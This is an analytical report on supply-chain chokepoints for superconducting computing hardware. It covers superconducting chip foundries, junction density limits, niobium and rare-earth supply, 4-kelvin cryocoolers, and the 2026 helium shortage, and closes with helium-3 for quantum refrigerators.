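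Some steps in an ordinary chip foundry are too hot for superconducting chips. The aluminium oxide barrier in their Josephson junctions, which act as switches, degrades above about 200 °C, while ordinary chip wiring goes through steps at up to 400 °C. A foundry would have to replace many of its usual recipes with lower-temperature ones, which fill narrow holes less well. It would also have to use niobium instead of copper, keep hydrogen out of the niobium because hydrogen changes the junctions' behaviour, and test the finished chips at 4 kelvin. Few foundries would do all this for customers who order a handful of wafers a year. *Fabrication Process and Properties of Fully-Planarized Deep-Submicron Nb/Al-AlOx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2014) reports that the field's stagnation had been attributed partly to its tiny funding, which kept researchers from using modern tools.

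Imec in Belgium is trying to remove the heat problem by replacing niobium with niobium titanium nitride and the aluminium oxide barrier with amorphous silicon. According to *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024), niobium titanium nitride tolerates 420 °C. It also reports that imec has made junctions 210 to 500 nanometres across, with less than 2% variation in size over a 300-millimetre wafer. The planned chip has 16 metal layers.

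Imec's process could run in a modern factory, but it needs more advanced lithography than Lincoln Laboratory's process does. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* specifies lithography from the 28-nanometre generation, which normally requires immersion machines. Dutch export licensing of those machines would be a weak barrier for China, which already makes 28-nanometre chips.

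### Who runs the six lines?

| Line | Country | Owner or main funder | Main superconducting work | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | United States | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Digital logic, with a separate service for quantum devices | Research partners |
| SEEQC | United States | Private investors | Digital chips that control quantum computers | Yes, it sells wafer fabrication |
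| SkyWater | United States | IonQ | Quantum processors | Yes, it is a contract foundry |
| AIST | Japan | Japanese government | Digital logic | Mainly research partners |
| SIMIT | China | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Digital logic | Mainly research partners |
| Imec | Belgium | Flemish government and industrial partners | Digital logic, still in development | Partners in joint projects |

Lincoln Laboratory has published the most advanced niobium process. *Progress Toward Superconductor Electronics Fabrication Process With Planarized NbN and NbN/Nb Layers* (Tolpygo, Mallek and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version with ten superconducting layers, also on 200-millimetre wafers.

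The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) had versions of its fabrication process with nine and ten niobium layers by 2016, according to *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016). One AIST test chip had 68,990 junctions.

Judging by the published evidence, the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT) is further behind. *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a process with seven niobium layers and 19 patterning steps, which the team had tested only on small circuits such as single logic gates. China already had the essential steps by then, including the polishing, and may have advanced since.

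SEEQC, in Elmsford, New York, inherited its factory from Hypres, which former members of IBM's superconducting computer project founded in 1983. SEEQC was still private in early December 2026, though it had agreed in January to merge with Allegro and had since filed to sell shares on Nasdaq. BlueYard Capital, its first institutional backer, remains a major shareholder, according to Quantum Computing Report. Quartr's *SeeQC (SEQC) investor relations material* gives its 2025 revenue as $4.2 million, about 95% of it from quantum engineering work, and says that management sees substantial doubt about whether the company can keep going for another year. If SEEQC failed, the United States would lose its main commercial source of superconducting digital chips.

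D-Wave began making its quantum processors at SkyWater's factory in Bloomington, Minnesota, when Cypress Semiconductor still owned it. IonQ, which builds quantum computers from trapped ions, completed its $1.8 billion purchase of SkyWater on 31 July 2026 (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). SkyWater now operates as an IonQ subsidiary (The Quantum Insider, *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology*, 2026).

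The US Federal Trade Commission looked into whether IonQ might shut its rivals out of SkyWater's factory. Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, concluded that SkyWater was not a "must have" supplier. SkyWater reported only eight quantum customers at the end of 2025, and they could use other foundries or build their own facilities. A company that designs digital logic would have fewer alternatives, because most of the alternative facilities Meador lists make quantum devices.

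### Could a quantum line make digital chips?

Superconducting quantum and digital chips share materials and many tools, but a typical quantum chip has far fewer junctions and wiring layers. Its designers leave out as much glass as they can, because glass absorbs energy from the quantum bits. A digital chip needs glass between all its layers, and its junctions have to carry more current per square micrometre.

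Lincoln Laboratory therefore treats them as separate services. Its quantum foundry, SQUILL, has delivered more than 400 devices to outside researchers and has moved from 50- to 200-millimetre wafers, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *SQUILL Foundry*. SEEQC is participating in a publicly funded programme in Albany, New York, that is developing superconducting quantum bits on 300-millimetre wafers, according to NORDTECH's *SEEQC Awarded Participation in U.S. CHIPS Act–Backed Microelectronics Commons* (2026). Neither provides the many layers of wiring that digital logic needs.

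D-Wave's quantum processors surround their quantum bits with superconducting digital circuits that set each bit's controls. SkyWater's experience with these processors would therefore transfer to digital logic better than experience with ordinary quantum chips would.

### How far behind a GPU are they?

Superconducting digital chips rarely have more than 100,000 junctions. In *Characterization of Flux Trapping in and Fabrication of Large-Scale Superconductor Circuits*, Golden, Parmar and colleagues (2025) found very few circuits with millions of junctions, mainly shift registers, which are simple chains of identical cells that pass bits along, and D-Wave's processors. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, introduced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, about two million for each junction on a 100,000-junction chip.

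Density explains much of the gap. Lincoln Laboratory has reached about 15 million junctions per square centimetre, roughly a thousandth of the transistor density of advanced chips. Working designs are usually much sparser. *Development of Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions For a Ten-Superconductor-Layer Fabrication Process* (Tolpygo, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a set of standard logic cells from a US intelligence programme has only 500,000 junctions per square centimetre, a thirtieth of what the laboratory can make. It attributes the low density to underdeveloped design software.

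Higher clock speed makes up for some of this. Imec plans to run its circuits at 30 gigahertz, about 17 times the clock speed of an Nvidia H100. If each junction did as much per clock cycle as a transistor, 4.8 billion junctions could match the H100's 80 billion transistors. That assumption is generous, because superconducting circuits need many splitters and storage elements.

| Process or design | Junctions per cm² | Area for 4.8 billion junctions |
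|---|---|---|
| Imec's goal | 400 million | 12 cm² |
| Lincoln Laboratory's densest circuits | 15 million | 320 cm² |
| Imec, September 2026 | 3.8 million | 1,260 cm² |
| Standard logic cells | 0.5 million | 9,600 cm² |

The H100 covers about 8 square centimetres, and a whole 200-millimetre wafer covers 314. Designers would have to join many superconducting chips together. *Extremely Large Area (88 mm X 88 mm) Superconducting Integrated Circuit (ELASIC)* (2023) describes a superconducting carrier, 88 millimetres square, that Lincoln Laboratory has developed for this purpose.

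### Why smaller junctions don't solve it

In Lincoln Laboratory's densest circuit, the junctions take up only 11% of the area. The loops that store and steer flux quanta, and the transformers that power them, take up about 70%. Each loop needs an inductance L, which measures how much magnetic flux a current produces. For a typical design, L is about Φ₀/(πI), where Φ₀ is the flux quantum and I is the junction's critical current. At a critical current of 100 microamperes, L is 6.6 picohenries. A niobium line a quarter of a micrometre wide has to be almost 12 micrometres long to provide that. Reducing the critical current makes the junction smaller, but it makes the line longer and the circuit more vulnerable to noise.

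Niobium nitride can shorten the line to about 1 micrometre because its electron pairs are harder to accelerate, and their inertia acts as extra inductance. Tolpygo and Mallek's group expects this to allow about 100 million junctions per square centimetre, but considers it highly unlikely that superconducting circuits will ever be as dense as ordinary ones. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes removing the inductors to increase density a hundredfold. If a factory could make such circuits reliably, the group's pessimism about density would look premature.

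Magnetic fields are another problem because, as a chip cools, any remaining field can get trapped in the niobium as tiny whirlpools of current that disrupt nearby junctions. Even in a field of 1 microtesla, about a fiftieth of the Earth's, a 5-millimetre chip could contain about 12,000 of these whirlpools. Designers cut slots called moats into the metal to trap the field at a safe distance from the junctions.

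After a 2015 test of a 72,800-junction chip, the chip's designers concluded that trapped flux no longer limited large circuits. Golden and colleagues had more mixed results. Their chips with narrow moats worked after every cooldown, but chips with two metal ground planes less than 0.6 micrometres apart never did, which limits how closely designers can stack the layers.

The same tests found about one manufacturing defect per million junctions. At that rate, if defects occur at random, about 90% of chips with 108,500 junctions will have none, compared with 37% of chips with a million junctions and one in 22,000 chips with ten million. A defect doesn't always stop a circuit from working, and designers can add spare parts, as GPU designers do. But a chip with billions of junctions would need many spares or a much cleaner process.

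Memory is even harder. The smallest shift-register cell that Golden and colleagues describe measures 7 by 4 micrometres and holds one bit. An ordinary memory cell made on a 5-nanometre process takes up less than a thousandth of that area. Storing a language model with 8 billion 4-bit weights in shift-register cells would take about 29 wafers, and the data could only be read in order. Designers therefore expect to keep most data in ordinary memory chips at a warmer stage of the cooler, so superconducting computers would probably still depend on the same three memory companies as GPUs.

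### Is niobium a chokepoint?

Brazil mines about 90% of the world's niobium, and Canada mines most of the rest. The Brazilian company CBMM dominates production. Chinese companies own 15% of CBMM, and a group of Japanese and South Korean companies owns another 15%. The Chinese company CMOC owns a second Brazilian mine.

The supply of niobium is as concentrated as that of many materials under export control, but chips need very little of it. The niobium layers in Lincoln Laboratory's 2015 process have a total thickness of about 1.7 micrometres, which comes to 0.46 grams for a whole 200-millimetre wafer before etching. If only a tenth of the sputtered metal lands on the wafer, each wafer uses 4.6 grams, which would cost less than $5 even at $1,000 per kilogram.

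Matching a million H100s with the sparsest design in the table would take about 31 million wafers and 140 tonnes of niobium. At Lincoln Laboratory's highest density, 5 tonnes would be enough. The world mines roughly 100,000 tonnes of niobium a year, mostly to strengthen steel. A Brazilian embargo would threaten steelmakers long before it stopped anyone from building a superconducting computer, and a chip maker could easily store several years' supply.

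Sputtering needs purer niobium than steelmaking does, so the few companies that refine it matter more to chip supply than the mines do. Companies in the United States, Japan and China already make very pure niobium for particle accelerators, and no single government could cut off supply from all of them.

### A chokepoint or an immature industry?

The small number of production lines seems to reflect the industry's immaturity more than a barrier like the one protecting ASML. ASML has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet machines, despite a large market, because the machines are so hard to copy. By contrast, few companies have tried to make superconducting digital chips, because hardly anyone buys them. Even the better-funded quantum industry lacks the shared design rules and reproducible junctions that would let designers send their work to any foundry, according to *Advances in Josephson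 Junction Materials and Processes Toward Practical Quantum Computing* (2025).

The cost of a second line depends on its size. SEEQC completed a $3 million expansion of its 12,000-square-foot factory and test centre in 2022 (Mid Hudson News, 2022). That is a plausible budget for upgrading a small line that already has staff and equipment, but not for building one from nothing.

IBM is due to receive $1 billion from the US government for Anderon, a quantum chip foundry in Albany, and has said it will match the money, according to Particle News. GlobalFoundries is due to receive $375 million for quantum manufacturing. Both awards were non-binding when the government announced them in May 2026. A production line for superconducting digital chips that could supply data centres would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, though converting an old 200-millimetre factory could save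 a good deal.

Learning the process takes longer than buying the machines. Lincoln Laboratory spent the six years up to 2019 developing successive versions of its digital process, according to *Planarized Fabrication Process With Two Layers of SIS Josephson Junctions* (2019), and had already worked on niobium junctions for quantum devices. Imec had working wires but unfinished junctions in early 2023, and took until September 2026 to reach the density in the table. An experienced chip laboratory should therefore allow at least three or four years to produce dense circuits, and longer to make them reliably.

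For now, the United States could delay a foreign start-up by refusing it access to the American lines, especially if Japan and Belgium did the same. It could not delay China this way, because China has its own line and can buy or build the ordinary tools. American officials would also have trouble telling a superconducting chip for AI from one that controls a quantum computer, because SEEQC makes both from the same layers.

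Success at imec would change who has leverage over the supply chain. If niobium titanium nitride chips can be made in ordinary 300-millimetre factories, as Snowcap expects, then TSMC, Intel, Samsung and GlobalFoundries could all learn to make them. SMIC in China could too, using the immersion lithography machines it already owns.

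## Who makes 4-kelvin coolers, and where does their helium come from?

Companies in Japan, the United States and Finland lead the market for small 4-kelvin coolers, and Linde and Air Liquide build most of the large plants. All of these machines use helium, because every other gas is solid at that temperature. The United States and Qatar produced about three-quarters of the world's helium in 2025. In 2026, a war cut off much of Qatar's supply.

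### How a small cooler reaches 4 kelvin

A cryocooler works by letting compressed helium expand. In a Gifford-McMahon cooler, a compressor at room temperature sends helium at about 20 atmospheres through a hose to a closed cylinder. A displacer slides back and forth in the cylinder and pushes the gas from one end to the other. Inside the displacer is a regenerator, a porous material that stores heat. The cooler repeats four steps about once a second:

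1. With the displacer at the cold end, a valve lets high-pressure helium into the warm end.
2. The displacer moves to the warm end. This pushes the helium through the regenerator, which takes up its heat, and into the cold end.
3. The valve opens a path back to the compressor's low-pressure side. The helium expands, gets colder and absorbs heat from whatever touches the cold end.
4. The displacer returns and pushes the cold helium out through the regenerator, which cools down ready for the next cycle.

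One cylinder typically gets down to about 40 kelvin. A second, narrower cylinder attached to its end repeats the process and reaches 4 kelvin.

A pulse-tube cooler has an empty tube instead of a displacer, and the gas in the tube acts as the piston. A narrow opening between the tube's warm end and a reservoir delays the gas's movement relative to the pressure changes, so gas near the cold end expands just before it flows back to the regenerator and returns colder than it left. Makers of quantum computers like this design because it has no moving parts at the cold end, so it vibrates less and has no cold seals to wear out. It usually needs somewhat more electricity than a Gifford-McMahon cooler for the same cooling.

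### How a large helium plant works

In a large plant, the helium flows continuously. Compressors at room temperature raise its pressure, and heat exchangers cool it using the cold gas returning from the equipment. Part of the helium spins small turbines, which cool it further by drawing energy out of it. The rest expands through a valve or a last turbine, and some of it turns to liquid. The liquid boils at 4.2 kelvin as it cools the equipment, and the vapour returns through the heat exchangers.

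Particle accelerators drove the development of these plants. In *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators*, Lebrun (2026) describes how the European laboratory CERN went from 400-watt machines in the 1970s to 18-kilowatt ones in the 1990s. An important step was the switch to oil-lubricated screw compressors, which are much cheaper to buy and maintain. The oil would freeze in the cold parts, so filters and charcoal must reduce it to below one part per million.

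A helium plant needs much less power if the vapour comes back cold. *Cryostat Design* (2015) gives the minimum power for liquefying room-temperature gas as 6.6 kilowatts for each gram per second. Liquid boiling at that rate absorbs about 21 watts, and removing that heat at 4.2 kelvin takes a minimum of only 1.5 kilowatts. A data centre that let its vapour warm up before returning it would therefore need more than four times the minimum power, unless it used the cold vapour for something else, such as cooling its wiring.

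### How much electricity does the cooling take?

A cooler that removes Q joules of heat at a temperature Tc also removes Q/Tc of entropy, and it has to release at least that much entropy at room temperature, Th. If it uses W joules of work, it releases Q + W joules of heat, so (Q + W)/Th must be at least Q/Tc. The work per joule removed, W/Q, is therefore at least Th/Tc − 1. For 300 and 4.2 kelvin, that minimum is 70 watts of electricity per watt of cooling, slightly less than the 74 given earlier for 4 kelvin.

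Small coolers fall far short of this limit. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* gives an efficiency of 2% of the ideal for pulse-tube coolers that remove about 1.5 watts, or 3,500 watts of input power per watt of heat removed. Many commercial models do worse, partly because they also remove tens of watts at the warmer first stage.

Large plants are much more efficient. According to Lebrun, the newest plants for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reached 28% of the ideal efficiency, which works out to 250 watts of power per watt of cooling at 4.2 kelvin. HERA, a German accelerator, had earlier needed 280 at 4.4 kelvin. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) puts the best systems below 400. *Cryostat Design* gives about 360, or about 20% of the ideal efficiency, but also says that large plants approach 30%, which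 would be 235. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* also gives 20% for Linde's largest liquefiers.

Imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* describes a design to which these ratios can apply. A stack of 100 circuit boards, about the size of a shoebox, would perform 20 billion billion 16-bit operations per second. It would produce 1 kilowatt of heat at the cold end, and imec allows 500 kilowatts at room temperature.

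| Cooling | Share of the ideal | Watts per watt at 4.2 K | Electricity for 1 kW of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 100% | 70 | 70 kW |
| Plant as efficient as the LHC's | 28% | 250 | 250 kW |
| Ordinary large plant | 20% | 350 | 350 kW |
| Imec's allowance | 14% | 500 | 500 kW |
| Small coolers, 1.5 W each | 2% | 3,500 | 3,500 kW |

Imec's allowance looks reasonable, since a 1-kilowatt plant would be less efficient than the LHC's 18-kilowatt ones. At 500 kilowatts, the machine would perform 40 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Imec's figure of more than 100 trillion is consistent with this only if it refers to 8-bit operations and the machine skips multiplications by zero.

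About 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs would match the machine's speed, and they would draw 14 megawatts. The 667 small coolers would together draw 3.5 megawatts, a quarter of that. If the design really produces only 1 kilowatt of heat, large cooling plants are therefore convenient but not necessary.

This demanding target allows 10⁻¹⁶ joules for each multiplication and addition. Imec puts the energy of one switching junction at 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so 5,000 junctions could switch per operation. The arithmetic circuit has about 8,000 junctions, according to *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*. If most of them switched, almost no energy would remain for the on-chip memory, the network and the links to the outside.

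Heat also leaks in through the wires. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* describes a design in which 30,000 thin copper wires connect each board to memory chips at 77 kelvin. Each board's wires are 30 millimetres long and have a combined cross-section of 0.37 square millimetres, so they would conduct at most about 0.75 watts, or 75 watts for 100 boards. The design can tolerate this heat, but it uses 7% of the cooling budget even when the computer is idle.

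The memory needs its own cooling, at 77 kelvin. A hundred boards would have 6,400 memory packages. If each package gives off 2 watts and removing each watt takes 10 watts of electricity, cooling them would add about 130 kilowatts to imec's figure of 500 kilowatts, unless that figure already includes it.

### Who makes the machines?

| Company | Where it makes them | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Heavy Industries | Japan | Small coolers, mainly Gifford-McMahon |
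| Bluefors, a Finnish company that owns Cryomech | New York State | Small pulse-tube coolers |
| Pride Cryogenics | Nanjing, China | Small coolers |
| Linde | Switzerland | Large plants |
| Air Liquide | France | Large plants |
| Fullcryo | China | Large plants |

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is probably the largest market for 4-kelvin coolers, because hospitals buy several thousand scanners a year. A typical scanner keeps its superconducting magnet in liquid helium and uses one small cooler to turn the vapour back into liquid. Laboratories and makers of quantum computers buy most of the rest. Chip factories also use many Gifford-McMahon coolers in their vacuum pumps, but those run at 10 to 20 kelvin.

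Fifty of imec's machines would match a million H100s. Cooling those fifty machines would take about 33,000 coolers of 1.5 watts each, as many as the MRI industry buys in several years. A buyer on that scale would use large refrigeration plants instead. Fifty 1-kilowatt plants would have less than half the combined capacity of the eight plants at the LHC.

Japan, the United States and Finland could together deny a country the best-known small coolers, and Switzerland and France could do the same with large plants. It would be hard to cut off China, where Pride already makes 4-kelvin coolers. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also completed a helium refrigerator that removes 2.5 kilowatts of heat at 4.5 kelvin, more than twice what imec's design needs.

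Large plants are easy to count because companies build them to order for few customers. Officials would also have to track older plants, which can last for decades and change hands. Lebrun reports that two of HERA's three refrigerators now cool an X-ray laser, and that Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States still uses a plant it bought for an accelerator it never finished. Small coolers are harder to track because a buyer could take one out of a used MRI scanner.

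### Rare earths in the coldest stage

The regenerator in a small cooler depends on unusual materials because common metals store very little heat near 4 kelvin. Warming a kilogram of copper by 1 kelvin takes about 385 joules at room temperature but only about 0.1 joules at 4 kelvin, where its atoms can hardly vibrate. Lead stores more heat than copper, but below about 10 kelvin it still stores too little to cool the helium passing through it.

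Some compounds of rare-earth metals can still store heat at these temperatures. Their atoms act as small magnets that line up when the compound is cold enough. Warming the compound by a few kelvin knocks them out of line, which absorbs a lot of heat. This happens at around 10 kelvin and somewhat below in erbium nickel and holmium copper, and at about 5 kelvin in gadolinium oxysulfide, so manufacturers often put gadolinium oxysulfide at the coldest end. They make the compounds into beads a fraction of a millimetre across and pack them into the second stage.

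China refines over 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Its controls treat the three metals differently:

| Metal | Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gadolinium | Export licence, since April 2025 | In force |
| Holmium | Export licence, announced in October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
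| Erbium | Export licence, announced in October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China suspended the October rules for a year as part of the Busan truce. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it by two months and gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

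The October package also covered goods made abroad that contained more than a set share of Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology, according to the Japanese trade site Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か*. If China brought that rule back, it might apply to a Japanese cooler containing Chinese holmium. Separately, China's January 2026 restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan are still in force and could cover gadolinium for Sumitomo or its suppliers.

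Each cooler needs little holmium. If a cooler contains 400 grams of holmium copper, which is 57% holmium by weight, its holmium would cost $23 at $100 per kilogram, while the cooler sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The 33,000 coolers in the example above would need about 7.5 tonnes of holmium. A manufacturer could store several years' supply in a cupboard, but one that had no stock when licences stopped could lose months of production.

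Designers can also avoid the rare earths, for example by cooling the helium to about 15 kelvin in an ordinary two-stage cooler and then letting it expand through a valve, as in the last step of a large plant. Sumitomo sells coolers of this type. Large plants have no regenerators, so China's controls on these three metals wouldn't stop anyone from cooling a superconducting data centre.

### How much helium does a superconducting computer need?

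Both kinds of small cooler reuse a sealed supply of helium. If the compressor, hoses and cylinder hold 20 litres of gas at 16 atmospheres, that helium would fill about 0.3 cubic metres at normal pressure. It weighs 55 grams and would have cost about $4 in 2025. For 667 coolers, the total is around 200 cubic metres.

A large plant needs more helium because it fills pipes and vessels with liquid. The LHC contains 135 tonnes of helium and has eight 18-kilowatt plants, or 0.94 kilograms per watt of cooling. At the same ratio, imec's 1-kilowatt machine would need 940 kilograms, or about 5,500 cubic metres of gas. That would cost $67,000 at the 2025 price of about $12 per cubic metre. This estimate is probably too high, since about 60% of the LHC's helium is in magnets spread around a 27-kilometre tunnel.

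After that, the operator only has to replace losses. Helium escapes through seals and joints, and technicians lose some during repairs. A power cut is worse because the liquid boils when the compressors stop, and the operator has to capture the gas or release it. CERN keeps helium in tanks of 250 cubic metres at 20 atmospheres, and two of these would hold all the helium in a 1-kilowatt system. CERN's gas tanks hold only about half of its helium, so when it warms up the whole machine, it also stores liquid in large insulated tanks and returns some helium to its suppliers under contracts to get the same amount back later.

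Fifty such systems, enough to match a million H100s, would need about 280,000 cubic metres of helium for the first fill, or 0.15% of world production in 2025. If careless operators lost a quarter of it each year, they would need another 70,000 cubic metres to replace each year's loss.

Recycling the helium is essential. In *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, Joshi (2025) calculated that a data centre cooled by buying liquid nitrogen and letting it boil away would spend as much on nitrogen as an ordinary 5-megawatt data centre spends on electricity, even if it produced 45 times less heat. Removing 1 kilowatt of heat by boiling off helium would take 9 million cubic metres a year, almost 5% of world production. At the 2025 price, that helium would cost $108 million, compared with about $440,000 for the 500 kilowatts of electricity in imec's design.

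### Where helium comes from

Uranium and thorium in rock give off helium as they decay, and some of it collects in the same underground traps as natural gas. Producers cool the gas until everything else turns liquid, then purify the helium that remains. Most helium is a by-product, so its price has little effect on natural gas production. Some newer projects, though, drill for helium itself.

In *Helium and Rare Gases*, Goodin (2026) estimates helium production in 2025 as follows. The country figures do not add up exactly to the total because they are rounded and smaller producers are left out.

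| Country | Million cubic metres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 43% |
| Qatar | 63 | 33% |
| Russia | 18 | 9% |
| Algeria | 11 | 6% |
| Canada | 6 | 3% |
| China | 3 | 2% |
| Poland | 3 | 2% |
| World | 190 | 100% |

These figures are for ordinary helium-4. Helium-3, which dilution refrigerators need, comes from different sources, and the world makes only about 40,000 litres of it a year.

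The United States used to keep a national helium reserve in Texas, but Congress ordered its sale in 2013 and the gas company Messer bought the system in 2024. Goodin lists no government stockpile.

MRI accounts for 15% of American helium use. Laboratories and specialty gases account for 22%, balloons and airships for 17%, and controlled atmospheres, optical fibre and semiconductors together for another 17%. Nothing can replace helium below about 17 kelvin, according to Goodin, so a superconducting computer can't switch to another coolant. MRI manufacturers have reduced the helium their scanners need, and some new models hold only a few litres of liquid, compared with well over a thousand in older ones.

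### The 2026 shortage

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Qatar's helium comes from Ras Laffan, a huge natural gas complex on the Persian Gulf. The complex stopped production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks, according to The Oregon Group, an investment research site. The Strait of Hormuz, which ships must pass through to leave the Gulf, was soon almost closed.

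Other governments then protected their own supplies. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). China's ban could remove little helium from the market, because China produces less than 2% of the world's helium and imports about 85% of what it uses, mainly from Russia and Qatar.

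By October, spot prices had tripled since the war began, a former Air Liquide executive said in Cailian Press's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). Helium was trading at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, or $22 to $43 per cubic metre. At those prices, filling imec's machine would have cost $120,000 to $240,000, a small expense for a computer meant to replace 20,000 GPUs. Analysts thought a long shortage could push prices above their earlier peak of $2,000 per thousand cubic feet.

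Qatar restarted part of its helium production in the second half of the year, and some ships passed through the strait despite the danger, but volumes stayed far below their pre-war level. Qatar says full recovery will take at least three years. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) gives an estimate of three to five years for the repairs. Karen Hui, a researcher at the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, told Krugel that Qatar probably wouldn't restart fully until it trusted that the strait was safe.

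American helium exports have filled part of the gap. The United States became the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Cailian Press reports that American exports have risen by 70% since the war began. Over a full year, that increase over 2025 would come to about 27 million cubic metres, less than half of Qatar's former output.

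The United States probably can't sustain this level of exports. If exports stayed 70% higher, with production and imports at their 2025 levels, American users would be left with 24 million cubic metres a year, compared with the 51 million they used in 2025. Some suppliers have been drawing on helium stored underground, which can't continue indefinitely. The US Department of Energy says that extraction plants are at their limits and that new ones take years to permit and build.

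On 23 October the department put helium on its list of critical materials. The listing makes more federal financing available to producers and increases government monitoring, but it doesn't restrict exports. Restricting them now would be awkward, because the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that make most of the chips for American AI companies would be among the first harmed.

### Chip factories need helium too

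Chip manufacturing uses 10 to 15% of the world's helium, according to Krugel, and its share is rising. Factories blow helium behind a silicon wafer to carry heat away during etching, and they use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Cailian Press reports that Surya Iyer, president of the American chip maker Polar, said 40 to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium, in hundreds of manufacturing steps.

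At 2025 production levels, that share is 19 to 29 million cubic metres a year. Fifty of imec's machines would initially need about a hundredth of that amount, and much less in later years. GPU manufacturers need a steady supply of helium to keep making chips, although finished GPUs need none. A long shortage would therefore threaten the production of conventional AI chips sooner than it would threaten superconducting computers that were already running.

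A helium shortage would also affect the production of superconducting chips, which are made with the same kinds of etching and vacuum machines as other chips. A small developer might have trouble buying its first fill of helium, because suppliers in a shortage usually serve long-standing customers first. But it would be hard for a government to use helium against superconducting computing, because each buyer needs a few truckloads at most and the same market supplies hospitals, welders and balloon sellers.

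## Is helium-3 a chokepoint for AI hardware or only for quantum computers?

Helium-3 is a chokepoint for some quantum computers but, so far, not for any AI hardware. This rare, light form of helium lets refrigerators reach thousandths of a kelvin. Superconducting digital logic needs only 4-kelvin coolers, which use ordinary helium (helium-4), and photonic processors and neuromorphic chips can work at room temperature. The refrigerators that use helium-3 are also the best-documented test of export controls on this kind of input. The United States and its partners restricted exports of them in 2024, when Chinese companies were already learning to build their own.

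### How two kinds of helium reach millikelvin temperatures

Liquid helium-4 gets colder when a pump removes its vapour, but below about 1 kelvin too little evaporates to carry away much heat. Helium-3 evaporates more easily, so pumping can cool it to about 0.3 kelvin. Dilution refrigerators reach even lower temperatures by mixing the two.

Below about 0.87 kelvin, the mixture of helium-3 and helium-4 separates into two layers. The upper layer becomes nearly pure helium-3 as it cools. The lower layer is mostly helium-4, but even close to absolute zero about 6.6% of its atoms are helium-3. A helium-3 atom that moves from the upper layer into the lower one absorbs heat, much as a water molecule does when it evaporates. Because the lower layer can always hold some helium-3, this cooling works at temperatures where evaporation has practically stopped.

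A pump keeps the helium-3 moving by drawing vapour from the lower layer's liquid at a warmer point, about 0.7 kelvin, where nearly all the vapour is helium-3. Removing it pulls more helium-3 across the boundary. A pulse-tube cooler cools the returning vapour to about 4 kelvin, then heat exchangers cool it further with the outgoing liquid before it rejoins the upper layer.

With ideal heat exchangers, a dilution refrigerator's cooling power is about 84ṅT² watts, where ṅ is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second and T is the temperature in kelvin. According to Ivezic's *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem* (2026), the XLD1000sl, a large refrigerator from the Finnish company Bluefors, removes over 1,000 microwatts at 100 millikelvin. By this formula, that takes a flow of about 0.0012 moles per second. At 20 millikelvin, the same flow would remove 40 microwatts at best, and Bluefors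 specifies more than 30. The machine holds about 40 litres of helium-3, measured as gas at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. That is 1.8 moles, which would circulate once in about 25 minutes at this flow.

No other substance can replace helium-3 in this process. Only helium stays liquid at these temperatures, and helium-4 behaves differently. Helium-3 atoms are fermions, so no two can occupy the same quantum state. The first atoms to enter liquid helium-4 have less energy there than in pure helium-3, so they dissolve readily. Each additional atom has to take a higher-energy state, and at a concentration of 6.6% dissolving no longer lowers the energy. Helium-4 atoms are bosons, which can all share the lowest state, and in the refrigerator they form a nearly inert background.

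Superconducting quantum bits need such low temperatures because their two states are very close in energy. A typical quantum bit has a frequency f of about 5 gigahertz. At 20 millikelvin, its energy gap is 12 times the thermal energy (hf/kT, where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's), so heat puts it in the wrong state only about six times in a million. At 4 kelvin the ratio is 0.06, and the wrong state is almost as likely as the right one. In superconducting digital logic, a junction with a critical current of 100 microamperes releases about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules when it switches. That is 3,700 times the thermal energy at 4 kelvin, so the circuit does not need to be colder.

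### When would helium-3 matter to AI?

Helium-3 would matter to AI if quantum computers started doing useful AI work. *Regulatory measures on goods and services in the quantum computing industry* (Alavi and Guryanova, 2025) describes today's machines as interesting testing grounds for quantum machine learning. Nobody has yet shown that a quantum computer can train or run a large language model more cheaply than GPUs can.

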